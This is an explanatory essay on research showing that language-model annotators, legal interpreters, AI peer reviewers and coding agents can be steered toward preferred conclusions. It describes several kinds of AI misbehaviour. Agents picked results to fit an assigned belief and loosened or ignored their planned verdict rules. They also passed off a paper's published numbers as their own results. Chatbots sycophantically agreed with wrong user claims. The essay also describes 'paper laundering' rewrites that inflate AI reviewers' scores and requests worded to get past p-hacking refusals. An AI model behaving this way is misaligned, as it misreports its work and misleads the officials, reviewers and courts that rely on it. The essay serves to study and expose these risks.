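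The type of task mattered more. The risk was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour and above 65 per cent for some models on tasks such as ideology and factuality. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that labels depend strongly on the wording of the prompt when a task requires interpretation, and much less when it draws on solid outside knowledge. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the risk figures neatly, because detecting humour seems highly interpretive and judging factuality ought to depend on knowledge. A presenter probably can't tell in advance whether her task is low-risk.

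The style of the prompt, meaning how detailed it was and whether it included worked examples, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain, which seems to contradict the other results. No style of prompt, then, will protect a researcher from error. But wording can still matter for a single question, because a change can raise the result for one hypothesis and lower it for another while leaving the average the same. The official needs to find only one prompt that gives the result she wants on her question.

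### Newer models and other data

The researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier and capped each answer at 20 tokens, which left no room for the step-by-step reasoning that often improves newer models' answers. They also dropped every text on which the human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. The dropped texts were the ambiguous ones, which are presumably the hardest for a model too. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower than the study found.

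Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran a smaller test on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 4. They used three political datasets and changed only the source of the labels, which could still reverse the sign of a result. One dataset consists of politicians' tweets, labelled as civil or uncivil. The best chatbot-type model mislabelled 16 per cent of the civil tweets and 47 per cent of the uncivil ones. Another model caught noticeably more of the uncivil tweets but mislabelled more of the civil ones. A researcher could defend using either model, and the two would give different estimates of how rude politicians are.

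Three runs of Gemma 4 on one task had accuracy scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, so random variation between runs was not the main problem. Other models could still give different results from all three.

Asking several models doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera calculated what share of the tweets mislabelled by at least one model had been mislabelled by both. The average for chatbot-type models was 52%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. Five such models all mislabelled 298 of the tweets, about one in ten. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller type of model that the researchers had trained on human labels for this task, got 182 of those 298 right, but the five would have outvoted it on every one in a majority vote.

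Yang and Wang redid two published studies with other models as labellers. The first was a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which human graders had scored the pupils' essays. The original study reported an effect of 0.44, but with eight language models as graders the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The conclusion that the programme worked held with every model, but someone who wanted the programme to look less effective could have halved the effect by choosing a particular grader. All eight estimates were below the human one, so averaging them would not have reproduced it. The model whose scores agreed best with the human graders gave a fairly small effect, and a model that agreed less well came closest to the original.

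The second study was about Russian state television, which, according to the original paper, credits officials with good economic news and blames outsiders for bad news. Yang and Wang reproduced this finding with some models, but with others they got the opposite result, in which officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Neither paper repeats the 37 tasks, so the figure of 31 per cent may be out of date for the best models of 2026. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also think that critics hold language models to a standard that older methods rarely meet. Two trained people with the same instructions will label some texts differently, and one person may label the same text differently a year later. They particularly object to an earlier paper that compared several different models with a single pool of human workers, since one pool will look more consistent than a set of distinct models.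 A fair comparison would use several pools. The objection also applies to some extent to Baumann and colleagues, who compared 18 models with one set of human labels per task. Baumann and colleagues answer that "annotator hacking" is possible in theory, but that hiring one team after another costs too much to be practical. This difference matters to the official because she could not quietly recruit 90 teams of students, whereas the study had at least 90 configurations for every task.

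### What human labels can repair

The obvious remedy is to have people label some of the texts. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of doing this. The methods differed in how texts were chosen for people to label, how the model was picked, and whether the human labels were used alone, mixed with the model's labels, or used to correct the model's errors statistically.

With as few as 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10 per cent. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate between 30 and 38 per cent, even though the mixture contained far more data. A random sample of human labels is noisy but unbiased, and the significance test accounts for noise. With only 100 labels, a gap must be very large to count as significant. Adding many model labels makes the estimate more precise but also biased, so the test can find a significant gap where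 there is none.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that rarely finds any effect will rarely find a false one. Random labels gave false positives only 8 per cent of the time, but they missed 93 per cent of the real effects. A better argument for human labels is that 1,000 of them, used alone, brought the overall risk down to about 20 per cent, lower on average than any method that involved a model. However, 1,000 labels covered more than half the texts in several of the datasets, which held fewer than 2,000 texts each, even though the researchers had left out tasks in which human labels would have covered more than 70 per cent. A researcher with a million tweets would have labels for only 0.1 per cent of them and could not expect as low a risk.

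The statistical corrections use human labels to estimate the model's error. In the council speeches example, if people labelled a random sample of 100 speeches from each group, they would find, on average, that the model overcounts criticism by 4 percentage points in the capital and 8.9 elsewhere. Subtracting these figures returns both groups to 30 per cent and removes the false finding.

But each overcount is estimated from only 100 speeches, and that uncertainty raises the standard error of the gap from about 2.2 points to about 5.1. A gap would now have to be about 10 points wide to be statistically significant, up from about 4. Using the 200 human labels alone would require about 13 points, so the correction still helps here. If the model disagreed with people on 30 per cent of the speeches, however, this simple correction would give a noisier estimate than the human labels alone.

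Baumann and colleagues tested two more sophisticated versions of the correction. Design-based supervised learning gives every text a known chance of being selected for human labelling and uses that chance to weight the correction. Confidence-driven inference sends people more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled, accounts for this in the weighting, and adjusts how much to rely on the model. The second method reduced false positives to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, and the first also reduced them substantially. But with these corrections the researchers missed real effects or got their direction wrong much more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

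That drawback of the correction hurts a researcher who hopes to announce a discovery, but it helps an official who hopes to report that "the analysis found no evidence of a benefit". The official can also present her choice to apply the correction as the rigorous one.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of the lost precision by using the labels of several models together in the correction. Choosing the model that does best on a human-labelled sample helps less; it lowered the overall risk by about 4 points compared with using GPT-4o for everything. Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every configuration they tried.

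### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Judges in the United States often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary English speakers would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and the dispute depended on whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?", and described this in a concurring opinion, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's decision.

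His main reason was the breadth of the training data. He argued that models learn from everything between Hemingway and "gossip rags and comment threads", and so can give useful predictions about how ordinary people use words (quoted in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Prompting from the bench*). In a later case, *U.S. v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who threatens somebody with a gun has "physically restrained" them. There he more modestly suggested that chatbots could usefully supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools.

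Other supporters make stronger claims, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarises. They say a model can come closer to the majority's reading than a judge with a dictionary can, and that it is cheap. They also say it limits "dictionary shopping", in which a judge looks through dictionaries until he finds one that supports his reading. If that last claim were true, judges who used chatbots would do less choosing of sources to fit a conclusion they already hold.

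The experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Purushothama and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. Choi took five legal scenarios that supporters of the method had used, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each question, and found that the answers depended considerably on the wording. Waldon and colleagues used two scenarios to show that small edits to a prompt could easily change a model's judgement.

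In a larger test, Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each dispute. One version asked whether the person "is covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the order to "no or yes", offered the answers as options A and B, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered. The facts and the policy in each dispute stayed the same. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute, the model answered "covered" to at least one wording and "not covered" to at least one other. When asked the plainest version of the question, three of the models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

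The figure of 2,061 makes the better models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings are hard even for people, such as "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered", and a single slip on one of these counts as inconsistency. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models overall gave a unanimous answer in only 33 per cent of cases. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond basic text prediction, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

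Even if only one of nine wordings of a question produces a slip, a lawyer can try all nine and put the answer that most helps her client in her brief. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". Dictionary shopping is limited by the number of dictionaries, all of which the other side can check, but nobody can check every possible prompt.

A consistent answer might still be wrong, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people. In an earlier survey, more than 1,300 Americans had judged the same disputes, about 30 for each. The best combination, GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question, matched the majority 83 per cent of the time, but only after the researchers had used the survey itself to set the dividing line between yes and no. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's cracked bathtub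 leaked paint through her floor, and her policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

The survey also suggests that when the legal question is how ordinary people understand a word, a court can use the simpler method of asking some of them. Chief Justice John Roberts once said during a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions.

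### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

In the cases so far, the person asking the question has wanted a particular answer. The people being assessed also want a particular answer, and they can tailor the document that the model reads to get it.

Scientific journals and conferences send papers to other researchers for review, and some now use AI for part of the job. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. An AI-text detector classified 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated.

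They then tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score just by rewriting their papers. They picked 60 of the conference's papers at random and had an AI reviewer score each from 1 to 10. They gave each paper and its review to a second model, told it to rewrite the paper to earn a 10, and sent the result back to the AI reviewer. They call this "paper laundering". Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points. A rewrite cost about 25 cents and involved no human help, no new experiments and no hidden instructions to the reviewer.

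Style may not explain all of the increase in scores. The rewriting model was given the criticisms and told to address all of them, and one of the four prompts also included an instruction to use wording that would subtly bias an AI reviewer. Most changes were stylistic, adding cautious words such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some were more substantial, but Baumann and colleagues judged most of these to be invented, such as interpretations that the paper's results did not support. If they were right, some papers scored higher because of changes that made them worse.

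Some of the gain may be deserved, because clearer writing merits a higher score and the study didn't have human experts score the papers before and after. The gain is also modest. On the reviewers' scale, 4 means just below the standard for acceptance and 6 means just above it, so 0.45 points is less than a quarter of the distance between them and would matter mainly for borderline papers. But this is the average gain from a single attempt. An author with access to a similar reviewer could produce ten versions for $2.50 and submit the highest-scoring one.

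Human reviewing is also inconsistent. In an experiment at another large conference, different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers make different errors, which partly cancel out, while AI reviewers make the same ones. A trick that works on one human reviewer may well fail on the next, but the same rewriting prompts raised scores from all three reviewing models.

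The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The AI reviewers also repeated phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent. An editor who collects three favourable AI reviews of a laundered paper may therefore count them as three separate opinions, although they are closer to one.

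## Tests of AI agents as data analysts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used agents. A model that labels speeches supplies one column of a dataset, while an agent also chooses which columns to use, which people to leave out and which statistical method to apply, and then writes the conclusion.

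Suppose the official gives an agent the attendance, spending and test results of every literacy class in the country and asks whether the classes work. She may mention that she doubts it, or she may ask outright for evidence that they don't. Four studies from 2026 tested how agents respond to such requests. Their results mostly show that an outright request can change the answer, but they differ on whether stating a view is enough.

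### How much human analysts differ

Two of the four studies reuse a project with human researchers. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams chose, for example, which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by recent arrivals (the flow). Their estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

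*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the hypothesis was right. The share of a team's own results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions, so two teams with similar results could write different conclusions. The researchers later gave the same task to AI agents.

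*Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compared the project's teams by their views on immigration. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it lowers support for welfare, and teams that favoured it tended to find the reverse. Among 42 teams with a clear view, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points in the predicted change in support for the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

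This is suggestive, but researchers' politics aren't randomly assigned, so opponents and supporters of immigration may also have trained in different fields and learned different methods. The link is also weaker in the teams' conclusions than in their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues divided the teams into thirds by their attitude to immigration policy, 2 of the 24 most opposed teams concluded that the hypothesis was right, as did 2 of the 24 in the middle. With AI agents, unlike people, an experimenter can assign a political belief by writing a short paragraph.

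### Agents with opposite beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave forty Claude Code agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same survey data and the same question, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty received the persona of a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare. The other twenty received the persona of a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks it doesn't. The researchers did not ask any agent for a particular result.

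Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it ran ten specifications, looked at all its results so far and planned the next ten. After the last round it had to pick one of its 100 results as its main finding. Miao and colleagues repeated the exercise for three other disputes: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. An AI reviewer then screened the 160 chosen analyses, and the study's results cover only those that passed.

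On immigration, the agents split much as the human teams had, with an average gap of 0.020 between the two personas, or 72 per cent of the human gap. Measured in z (the estimate divided by its standard error), the gap was about nine times the human one (5.7 against 0.6), so the agents' disagreement appeared far more certain. Opposing personas also reported different results on the other three questions. Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced a similar split on immigration.

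Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so Sweden's figure for one year might be assigned to Japan in another. This removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The two personas still reported results 0.008 apart, about two-fifths of the gap on the real data. Any link the shuffle left by chance can't explain this difference, because both personas had the same shuffled file.

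The software logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could see when the gap between opposing personas appeared. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened steadily as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again at the end, when each agent picked a finding that fitted its persona better than its average result in round ten. Both the search and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

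The agents' notes show how this could happen without obvious misconduct. Two agents with opposite personas ran almost the same simple regression and found a slightly negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent noted that countries differ in many ways besides immigration and decided to compare each country with itself over time, which is a good idea. Across all the specifications, this adjustment made a positive result somewhat less likely, so the agent can't have known that it would help its case.

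The choice of immigration measure did help. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants had about a ninth of the odds of a positive result, while those that used the flow had about five times the odds. The odds of using the flow were roughly twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Neither measure is wrong, so a reader who saw only the final choice would have no reason to object.

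The underlying effect was also small. Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications from both personas and a neutral one, and 4,392 passed review. The median estimate was a fall in support of less than a fifth of a percentage point, and 71 per cent of the estimates were negative. Gelman and Loken warned about close cases like this.

### Studies in which a stated view changed little

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a much larger experiment of 4,946 runs. They tested two Claude models and two Qwen3 models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their ideology. For each question, they fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

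They also wrote five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced that it was true. The other two told the agent to look for support, and the stronger of these pressed the agent to find it by almost any means short of inventing data.

Stating an expectation did little to push the agents' answers in either direction. The doubtful and the convinced agents differed only modestly in how often they called a hypothesis "supported", and their p-values were similar to those of the neutral agents. The answers still varied a great deal, and on television news, even analyses that had passed an audit differed on the direction of the effect.

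Alizadeh and colleagues found that the prompt had even less effect. They gave the immigration task to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times per prompt. One prompt was neutral, and another opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wanted tougher laws. With either agent, the average estimate was −0.008 standard deviations under the neutral prompt and −0.007 under the other, a tiny shift away from the belief the agent had been given.

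The number of runs that ended in a verdict of "support" rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both increases could be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts would have had to rise from 2 to 9 for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test.

The stated belief seemed to change how the agents worked. Claude Code tended to include more countries and use simpler models, while Codex tended to add terms to its models. None of these shifts was statistically detectable on its own. They also didn't match the choices that had led human opponents of immigration to more negative estimates.

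### Asking for support

Asking outright for a supportive result had a much larger effect in most of the tests. Bertran and colleagues found that agents given the persona with the strongest instruction to find support returned "supported" verdicts more often than those given the doubtful persona, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 points on AI assistance for programmers. The 66-point difference is surprising because those data came from a randomised trial. Random assignment leaves much less room to argue about which other differences between people to adjust for, but the agents evidently still had enough other choices to reach different verdicts.

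An agent may refuse if a user simply asks it to p-hack. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) studied this over 640 sessions. Summarising this study together with work by Bertran and colleagues, Miao and colleagues report that ordinary or slanted wording changed results modestly, while explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates. The requests that got past refusals presented the search for a stronger result as a legitimate way to explore the data. An official acting in good faith would probably word her request that way anyway, since she wouldn't think of it as p-hacking.

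Alizadeh and colleagues tested a mild request of this sort in their third prompt, which told the agent to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then reported support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Codex reported support in 5 runs, compared with 3 under the neutral prompt, a difference that could easily be chance.

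### The same estimates with a different verdict

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Somebody who checked only the estimates would have thought the request had almost no effect, even though the conclusions had reversed.

This is possible because a verdict also needs a rule for turning estimates into an answer. Suppose the official's agent tests six outcomes of the literacy classes. Two improve significantly, three improve by amounts that chance could explain, and one gets worse. The answer is no if the rule for saying the classes work is that at least four outcomes improve significantly, but yes if the rule is that at least five improve by any amount.

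The two rules require very different amounts of evidence, but they can sound equally reasonable in a memo, and a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which one was used. If the classes did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, the data would satisfy the first rule about six times in a million and the second about 11 per cent of the time. Real outcomes are usually related, because a student who reads better probably also writes better, and this makes both rules easier to satisfy by chance.

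In one of Claude Code's runs under the request for support, the agent decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction were enough. In another, the test its plan called for came out non-significant. The agent acknowledged that the answer depended on the choice of summary, then used a looser count instead. In a third, it treated a p-value of 0.10 as good enough.

Alizadeh and colleagues think such loosening was rare and the main cause was the omission of rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, but only 8 of 20 did when the prompt asked for support. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under that request ended in support.

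Leaving out the rule can't explain most of the change, though. If 18 runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The change may be partly because the agent wrote rules and then ignored them, since the number of conclusions that cited a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. A rule in the plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

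The evidence that the estimates didn't change is also a little weaker than it looks. When the prompt asked for support for the hypothesis, which predicted a negative effect, the share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the request didn't steer Codex's choices, but someone seeking support would want fewer contrary results. With 20 runs per prompt, the fall may also be due to chance.

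The human project didn't test this, because nobody asked the 73 teams to look for support. If their employer asked them to, people might behave like Claude Code or like Codex.

### Is a stated belief enough?

The studies found different results on whether an official can sway an AI agent's analysis by stating her belief without asking for support. Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief was enough to produce opposing results, Bertran and colleagues found a modest effect, and Alizadeh and colleagues found no detectable effect. The experiments differ in so many ways that all three findings may be right.

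| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view | Strong belief, with a reminder in every round | Expectation that the hypothesis is true or false, stated at the start | Strong belief, stated at the start |
| Compared with | The opposite belief | The opposite expectation, and a neutral prompt | A neutral prompt |
| Use of earlier results | Ten rounds, each planned after seeing the last | The agent decides | Written plan before any analysis |
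| Result measured | One estimate chosen from 100 | One main estimate and a verdict | All estimates, and a verdict |
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Runs | 20 per persona and question | About 80 on average per persona, model and question | 20 per agent and prompt |
| Effect of the view | Clear gap | Modest | None detected |

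The most important difference between the studies is probably whether agents could use earlier results. An agent can't favour a method because of its results until it has seen some. Miao and colleagues saw almost no gap after the first ten specifications, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported much the same thing as Alizadeh and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a plan first and told them not to adjust the results, which largely prevents agents from choosing methods this way. But Bertran and colleagues let their agents revise freely, in sessions of up to 250 messages, and still found only a modest effect, so seeing earlier results may not be enough to produce a large one.

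The studies also counted different results. Miao and colleagues compared the single findings that the agents had picked, so the gap they found includes the effect of that choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate in a run, so an agent picking a favourite at the end would not change their result. The agents' verdicts could in principle have shown this selection, but Alizadeh and colleagues had told the agents that an earlier study found no general effect, which may have pulled the verdicts towards "no".

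Their task also gave the agents fewer choices. Every agent had to include all six survey questions and report effects for both the stock and the flow of immigrants. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the choices of survey question and immigration measure were among the best predictors of whether a result was positive or negative. Having fewer choices can't be the whole explanation, because the personas still disagreed in a version where Miao and colleagues fixed both.

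The study that found the largest effect used more strongly worded prompts. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the political personas also told the agent to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. Each round then began by reminding the agent of the perspective. These instructions go further than a passing remark that one expects the classes to be failing, though they don't ask for a particular result. The study also compared two opposite beliefs, which produces a bigger contrast than comparing one belief with none.

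Differences between models are harder to assess. Miao and colleagues found the gap with both Claude Code and Codex, so it isn't limited to one company's agent. Alizadeh and colleagues used later models from both companies, and those models may be less affected by such framing. Sample size explains less. Alizadeh and colleagues may have had too few runs to detect a moderate effect, but Bertran and colleagues had far more and still found little effect.

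None of the three studies varied these features one at a time. Researchers could find out which ones matter by rerunning the ten-round experiment without the reminders, then with a binding plan, then with the newer models. Until then, it is reasonable to expect little harm when an official mentions her view once and asks for a single planned analysis. There is more reason to worry if she works more or less as many people do, spending an afternoon going back and forth with an agent that knows her view and sees every result, then having it pick the best one.

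She could also get the answer she wants without telling the agent what it is. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. If its true rate is 10 per cent, 22 runs have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one supportive verdict. A run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, 22 runs would cost $37, although a larger model might cost more. She could then attach the supportive run in full, with its neutral prompt, and nothing in it would be false.

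### What a reviewer can see

If a department sends the official's chosen analysis to an expert, the expert may well approve it. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 chosen analyses, or 86 per cent, and pass rates for opposing personas didn't differ significantly. The reviewer was a different model from the one that had done the analyses. The researchers also had 40 analyses each checked by three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. At least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases, or 78 per cent.

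The reviewers received a summary of each specification, about as detailed as one in a published paper. They didn't see the other 99 results or know that the analyst had a persona. They judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question, and they were told not to fail an analysis just because they would have chosen differently. A reviewer could judge every analysis correctly and still miss the selection, because the summary didn't show it.

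A pass therefore means that the analysis had no obvious major flaw when judged on its own, but the estimate may still be wrong. The scrambled data contained no real effect, yet the analyses that passed review still split by persona. Readers also can't interpret the p-value in the usual way, because the agent picked the result from 100. Two opposing reports may still both be accurate, because one may estimate the effect of having many immigrants and the other the effect of many arriving.

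The human review was unreliable even as a check for plain errors. Individual experts passed 69 per cent of the analyses on average, and their agreement with one another was low, at 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. This means that two experts agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent if each had passed 69 per cent of the analyses at random. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, and a reviewer who passed everything would have matched it on 31. The experts found no major error in most of these analyses, but a different panel might have rejected a different set.

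A reviewer who sees the whole process can do better. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 53 and 57 per cent of the runs under the two personas that sought support, compared with 21 to 23 per cent under the other three. The auditor also mentioned searching through specifications and overclaiming much more often in its comments on the support-seeking runs.

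This isn't a direct comparison with the review of summaries, because agents told to find support behave more blatantly than agents with a belief, and a transcript may reveal those instructions. The auditor also used the same model as some of the analysts, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected that model's analyses least often, which could be because they were better or because it judged them more leniently.

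The auditor still passed nearly half of the runs aimed at finding support. If the director starts out thinking it equally likely that the official did or didn't ask for support, a pass at these rates should lower his suspicion only from 50 to about 37 per cent. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, filtering out the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but didn't remove them.

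A reviewer could learn more from logs of everything an agent tried. Miao and colleagues could use a description of the analytic choices alone to predict quite accurately whether an estimate would be positive or negative. Their proposed m-value relies on such logs.

### Checking a published result

A department might also use an agent to check an outside evaluation of the literacy programme, giving it the data and code behind the evaluation and asking whether the published figures hold up. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this task in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, using 221 questions about 54 published papers. For ten of the questions, the necessary data were missing, and the right response was to say so.

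Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten in every run when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code was right 63 per cent of the time and Codex 90 per cent. The agents sometimes took the expected number from the paper and presented it as their own result.

The researchers then kept the paper in the folder and added a prompt telling the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the ten impossible questions fell from 90 to 60 per cent, while Claude Code's rose slightly, from 63 to 70 per cent. The study reports a fall from 100 to 70 per cent for Claude Code, but the 100 per cent comes from runs without the paper, so access to the published answer, rather than the prompt, seems to have lowered its accuracy. Each figure is based on ten questions and three runs, so a few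 different answers could change these comparisons.

Codex's accuracy over all 221 questions rose from 65 per cent with the paper alone to 74 per cent when the prompt was added, partly because it gave up less often. The rise may not reflect better analysis, because the published figure was the correct answer to every question except the ten impossible ones. An agent that copied it would have scored as well as one that did the analysis. A department that wants an independent check would do better to withhold the published figures until the agent has produced its own.

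## Experiments on leading questions and agreeable answers

The agents that could read a published answer sometimes copied it. In an ordinary chat, the user often supplies the expected answer in how she asks the question.

Suppose the official asks a chatbot, "Why do so few working parents finish the literacy classes?" The question assumes that few do, and she will get reasons such as clashing shifts and the cost of childcare. If she asks, "How do the classes help working parents to finish?", the same chatbot with the same file will probably describe the evening sessions and the free crèche. Both answers can be accurate. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbots in dementia care, warns nurses about questions like "We are planning to implement X; how should we proceed?" That question leaves out whether to do X at all, so an answer that accepts X is no evidence that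 X is a good idea.

A user can also state her opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a test in which Wang and colleagues gave models remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". When X was wrong, models from seven families still agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. The data-analysis agents were mostly harder to sway with a stated view, perhaps because they had data to work through.

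If she dislikes the answer, she may reply, "That doesn't sound right", and the chatbot may back down. Some chatbots also keep notes from earlier conversations, so one that helped her draft a speech about wasteful programmes in March may favour her view in June without any hint from her. There is less evidence about the effect of these notes, but *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites early work suggesting that sycophancy can grow as models adapt to what a user has said before.

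### Why chatbots agree

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to score answers by predicting these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 55 times in 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. Agreeing answers then score only slightly higher, but training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the chatbot can end up agreeing far more than 55 per cent of the time.

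People seem to prefer answers that agree with them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated answers that took their side 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than answers that didn't. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 89 per cent agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy.

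Raters' preference for agreement may not be the only cause. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a user's hypothesis as a request to find support for it, or may continue the conversation in a way that fits what the user has already said. If so, some agreement would remain even if raters did not prefer it.

### Different behaviours with one name

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that the papers covered rather different behaviours. They sorted these behaviours by what the model defers to and whether it does so openly. The table applies their categories to the official's case and gives the number of papers on each in brackets, with some papers counted in several categories.

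| What the chatbot defers to | Openly | Through tone or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | It drops a correct attendance figure when she disputes it (44) | It answers a question based on a wrong figure without correcting it (11) |
| An opinion | It agrees that the programme is poor value (30) | It picks out the evidence for closure and omits the rest (16) |
| Her ability or character | It calls her draft brilliant (12) | It quietly holds her draft to a lower standard (1) |
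| Her feelings | It says her frustration is justified, whether or not it is (11) | It leaves out criticism that might upset her (5) |

A model can do well on one measure of sycophancy and badly on another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of whether models give in when users dispute facts, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. A claim that a new model is "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless readers know which behaviour it refers to.

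Selective use of evidence is probably the most serious of these behaviours in AI-generated analysis, because the output may contain no error to find. Researchers have studied it much less than open agreement on facts.

In the survey, 94 per cent of the experts thought sycophancy is a significant problem, which is not surprising, since 47 of the 106 had written papers in the review. They agreed much less about what counts as sycophancy. Across 24 descriptions of model behaviour, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

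### When agreement is right

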